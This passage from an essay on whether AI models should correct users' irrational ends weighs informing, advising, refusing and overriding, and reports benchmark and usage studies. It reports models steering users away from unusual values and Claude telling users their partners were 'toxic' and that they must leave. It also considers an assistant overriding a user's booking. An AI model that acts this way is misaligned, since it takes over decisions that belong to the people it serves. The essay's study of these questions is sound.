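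Caligula is the case where an assistant most needs to refuse, but he is not clearly irrational on any of the five views. On Parfit's view, the pain of Caligula's victims gives him a strong reason to stop. But Parfit also thought that someone who cares about nobody else may be deplorable without being irrational. If assistants could refuse only irrational requests, they might have to help Caligula.

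### Why a mistake isn't a permission

A "yes" in the table means that something counts against what the person is doing, not that an assistant may stop them. A surgeon may be certain that a patient is wrong to refuse an operation, but she still can't operate without consent.

Respect for autonomy gives even someone who thinks that ends can be irrational a good reason to want an assistant to defer. A value-based theorist can count running one's own life among the things worth having, so if the assistant took over Cecile's booking, she would lose some of that control, even if the assistant is right about agony.

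The other reason is that the assistant may be wrong about which ends are irrational. Suppose it serves 100,000 people, one in 1,000 of whom has an irrational end, and it correctly judges 95% of irrational ends and 95% of all others. It will identify 95 of the 100 people with irrational ends, but it will also wrongly accuse 4,995 people whose ends are fine. Fewer than two in 100 of the people it accuses will have an irrational end.

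If the assistant only offers advice, most of those 4,995 people will be briefly annoyed and then carry on. If it takes over, it will interfere with thousands of reasonable lives to improve 95. Scale makes this worse, because a doctor with a strange idea of what makes life worth living can affect only her own patients, while an assistant used by millions would repeat the error everywhere.

A Humean may want the assistant to refuse some requests even though it finds nothing irrational in them. If Caligula asks for help finding victims, almost everyone else has reason to want the assistant to refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on, rather than simply satisfy its user's preferences. On their account, a good assistant might talk an angry person out of acting against his better nature, and might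 refuse outright to harm others. Such persuasion depends on the person's own standards, but the assistant can refuse to help someone like Caligula even if he has no better nature to appeal to.

A Humean developer might want the assistant to refuse for Cecile's sake, since wanting a stranger not to suffer is a legitimate end on Hume's view. But that end is the developer's, and an honest assistant would say so. It could tell her that its developers don't want it to help arrange needless agony. Telling her she was being irrational would be what Williams called bluff.

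### Informing, asking, advising, refusing and overriding

"Correcting" someone can mean several things. Cecile's assistant could do any of the following:

- inform her that tomorrow's operation means an hour of agony
- ask whether she wants to keep the booking, and why
- advise her to go in today
- refuse to book tomorrow, leaving her to ring the clinic herself
- override her by booking today's operation without her agreement.

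An assistant needs only a relevant fact to inform a user, not a theory of which ends are rational. It needs even less to ask a question, although a question can be a way of pressuring the user. "Do you really want to be in agony?" is hardly neutral, and neither is repeating the same information five times.

The views start to differ in practice when the assistant gives advice. A Humean assistant can appeal to other things Cecile wants, for instance by mentioning that she has a concert tomorrow evening and will be in no state to enjoy it. Parfit's assistant can also say that an hour of agony is just as bad on a Tuesday. Both leave the decision with her, provided she can see that they are giving advice. If the assistant hid tomorrow's appointments from her, it would be making the decision itself.

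Refusing usually leaves the person free to do what they want without the assistant's help. How intrusive a refusal is depends on the alternatives. If the clinic takes bookings only through the assistant, refusing to book Cecile an appointment for tomorrow is almost as intrusive as overriding her, but if she can phone the clinic herself, it is a nuisance.

Overriding someone needs much more justification, and the irrationality of their end isn't enough on its own. The case for it is strongest when it rests on the person's own commitments. A smoker might tell his assistant in the morning to ignore any order for cigarettes after midnight. An assistant that does so goes against his present desire, but with his authorization. The man in the burning hotel has given no such instruction, but he intends to live, and there is no time to discuss it. A robot that dragged him out of the window would be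 carrying out that intention. Nothing Cecile intends supports moving her operation, so the case for overriding her is much weaker, even if Parfit is right that she is making a terrible mistake.

### When the principal agrees that ends can be irrational

A principal who accepts that ends can be irrational might seem to have invited criticism of his own ends. Suppose Marcus has read Parfit and agrees that some ends are irrational. He spends his weekends and most of his savings collecting airline sick bags, and his assistant thinks collecting them is an irrational end.

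Marcus's belief that some ends are irrational doesn't imply that his collecting is. Nearly everyone accepts that some of their beliefs are false, but that doesn't commit them to thinking that any particular one is. Marcus may think that only ends like Cecile's are irrational, and collecting sick bags doesn't hurt anyone. If the assistant criticizes his collecting because it thinks that only friendship and knowledge are worth pursuing, it is applying its own standard rather than his.

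Marcus might instead hold a more specific view, that it is irrational to spend money on a hobby that no longer gives any pleasure. If he has also said that he stopped enjoying his sick bag collection years ago, the assistant can point out that his collecting conflicts with his own judgment. A Humean who requires coherence can accept this criticism, because it doesn't assume that Marcus's judgment about hobbies is true. Marcus could respond by giving up the collection or by deciding that pleasure isn't the point of it.

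Beliefs about reasons create a harder problem for a rule that lets assistants correct false beliefs but not ends. If Parfit is right, Cecile's belief that she has no reason to avoid Tuesday's pain is false, so an assistant following the rule could criticise her end by correcting that belief. It still couldn't criticise the original Tuesday man's end, because he can make the same choice without any such belief.

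Developers could avoid this by limiting the rule to facts that people can check without settling what is worth wanting, such as how long an operation hurts or what is in a bottle. The limit isn't neutral, because it stops the assistant from correcting what may be Cecile's most serious mistake. But a value-based theorist could accept it as a policy, much as a religious judge can keep theology out of her verdicts without doubting it. If Cecile asked about reasons, the assistant could still explain what Parfit and Street would say.

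Edelman and colleagues describe ways to judge whether a change in someone's values is an improvement from that person's own perspective. A new value may correct an error or omission in an old one, or explain how two values fit together. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact may come to see both as part of respecting the person they are talking to. An assistant could help Marcus by asking what he likes about sick bags. If he says he loves their design, he may discover that he would rather study airline posters. This seems a good way to discuss ends with someone who has doubts about them. It won't help much with Cecile, who doesn't feel that anything is missing from her attitude to Tuesdays.

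Marcus can also ask the assistant to tell him whenever he seems to be wasting his life. It then doesn't need to justify its criticism by appealing to his philosophical beliefs. But asking for its opinion doesn't give it permission to sell his collection.

### Serving longer-term flourishing

Some researchers want assistants to do more than wait for requests like Marcus's. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues argue in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that AI developers have concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology long concentrated on illness. An assistant can obey every safety rule and still leave its users worse off. Users may prefer flattery to the truth, or a quick answer to understanding, so a system trained to satisfy their preferences may not serve them well.

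Laukkonen and colleagues compare a good assistant to a doctor or lawyer. Clients want a lawyer to guide them with better knowledge and judgment, not just carry out instructions, although the final choice remains theirs. An AI that remembers a person's projects over months could similarly give those projects more weight than a passing impulse. It might also resist a short-term preference that conflicts with the user's stated long-term goals.

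This proposal is attractive, and a Humean can accept much of it. If a user says he wants to learn Spanish, an assistant that makes him attempt a sentence before translating it serves his own end. The comparison with doctors supports this kind of help better than it supports correcting ends. Most people see a doctor because they already want to be well, so her expertise is mainly about means. Nobody has comparable expertise in whether to care about Tuesdays, or at least none that Cecile has any reason to recognise.

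An assistant shouldn't always put a user's long-term goals first. A student might tell his assistant in January that he wants the best marks in his year, then ask it in May to clear his evenings so he can sit with his dying grandfather. It would be absurd for the assistant to resist. The newer wish isn't an impulse just because it is newer. The assistant has to work out which wish the student endorses now, and it can't do that from how long he has held each one.

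Laukkonen and colleagues recognise the danger of paternalism. They distinguish guidance that a person has consented to, and that aligns their actions with their own higher goals, from guidance towards goals somebody else has chosen for them. They want users to be able to choose between a system that simply follows instructions and one that supports their long-term development. They leave open when, if ever, an AI may resist someone's stated preferences for the sake of a longer-term good the person hasn't endorsed.

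Cecile's case raises that open question. She has stated no long-term goal that tomorrow's operation would frustrate. If she has chosen an assistant that promotes her health and comfort, it may fairly advise her to go in today, but the consent requirement seems to rule out that advice if she has chosen one that only follows instructions. So in her case the proposal gives nearly the same result as Humean instrumentalism, even though Laukkonen and colleagues discuss theories on which some things are good for people regardless of what they want.

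OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules describing the character they want their models to have and what the models must not do.

### What assistants do in practice

On the Humean view, a good assistant would correct people's factual errors and leave their values alone. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) measured these two behaviours separately, along with four others, in 25 AI models. For each behaviour, they had one model write 3,000 messages from imaginary users and rate their quality, then narrowed these down to 500 varied tests. Another model marked each reply out of ten, taking off points for specific faults.

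In the tests for correcting misinformation, the user sends a paragraph full of information, including one false claim, and doesn't ask for anything. The models' average mark was 39.6%, which is not the share of errors they corrected. Most models typically neither mentioned the false claim nor repeated it as true.

In the tests for avoiding value manipulation, the user states a very unusual value and must choose between it and a conventional benefit. For instance, a user who cares a great deal about palindromes might have to choose between a palindrome and more money. A model scores well if it accepts the value and helps the user act on it, and badly if it steers the user towards the money. Models averaged 42.1% on these tests, the highest average for any of the six behaviours. Anthropic's models averaged only 25.1%, although they did best overall, while Meta's averaged 56.2% and xAI's 52.0%.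 xAI's models also had the highest average for correcting misinformation, at 50.6%, so these results don't suggest that a model must be bad at one task to be good at the other.

The palindrome lover resembles the grass counter, and the marking follows the Humean view. On Parfit's view, a model that urges someone to take the money may be giving good advice. Even a Humean might object to some of the lost marks if the model was only checking that the user had noticed how much money was at stake. The low scores suggest that many models treated unusual ends as something to fix. But the scores come from single replies to invented users, so they don't show whether a model would have kept pushing after the user said no.

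The benchmark also tested whether models asked for important missing information. The average score was 24.2%, but four of the latest models scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. This is encouraging for people like Cecile, because asking is often the best thing an assistant can do before deciding whether there is anything to correct.

The marks seem reasonably trustworthy. When 468 people assessed 900 of the replies, the model's marks matched their average judgment more closely than individual people's judgments matched one another. But people disagreed a good deal, which isn't surprising when they had to judge whether a reply supported someone's agency.

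In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during a week in December 2025. They looked for ways an assistant might disempower someone by distorting their beliefs about reality, their value judgments or their actions.

They define a value judgment as distorted when it isn't true to the person's own values. In their example, an AI pressures someone who cares about a forest to put economic needs first. They add that pressure in the other direction would be just as disempowering. A Humean could accept this definition, since it doesn't depend on whether forests matter more than jobs. But by "values" they mean lasting principles rather than shallow preferences, so Cecile's indifference to Tuesdays might not count as one of her values.

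Chat records rarely show what someone's values really are, so Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for distortion. They graded it by how far users handed their moral judgments over to the AI. They rated the potential as none if the AI helped a user clarify their own values. They rated it moderate if the AI became the judge of right and wrong, for instance when a user asked it whether they were a good person, and severe if a user systematically left moral judgments to the AI and trusted only its guidance.

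Severe cases were rare. The most common was severe potential for distorted beliefs, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgments was less common but still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

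In the worst conversations about relationships, Claude called people's partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users that they had to leave. Nearly all the users whose value judgments were at risk had asked for a verdict, and they rarely disputed the one Claude gave. These cases are quite unlike an assistant forcing its values on Cecile, because the users wanted someone else to judge.

Sharma and colleagues found no case in this sample in which a user's value judgment had actually been distorted. But their method could detect distortion only if the user showed signs of it in the same conversation, for example by expressing regret. It could therefore miss users who had fully adopted the AI's values and so had nothing to regret.

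Their measure also doesn't show whether Claude's verdicts were right. Some of the partners it condemned may have been abusive, and a value-based theorist would want to know that before calling its advice a failure. But a person who hands over all their moral judgments has little protection when the AI is wrong. The definition also can't be the only guide to what an assistant should do, because a clear-headed Caligula who acted on his own values would count as fully empowered. Sharma and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding conversations in which users show malicious intent, because they think an AI shouldn't empower people to do harm.

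In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs that their value judgments or actions had actually been distorted. People often seem to like having an assistant judge for them, at least until they regret it, so user approval is a poor test of whether an assistant has respected someone's values.
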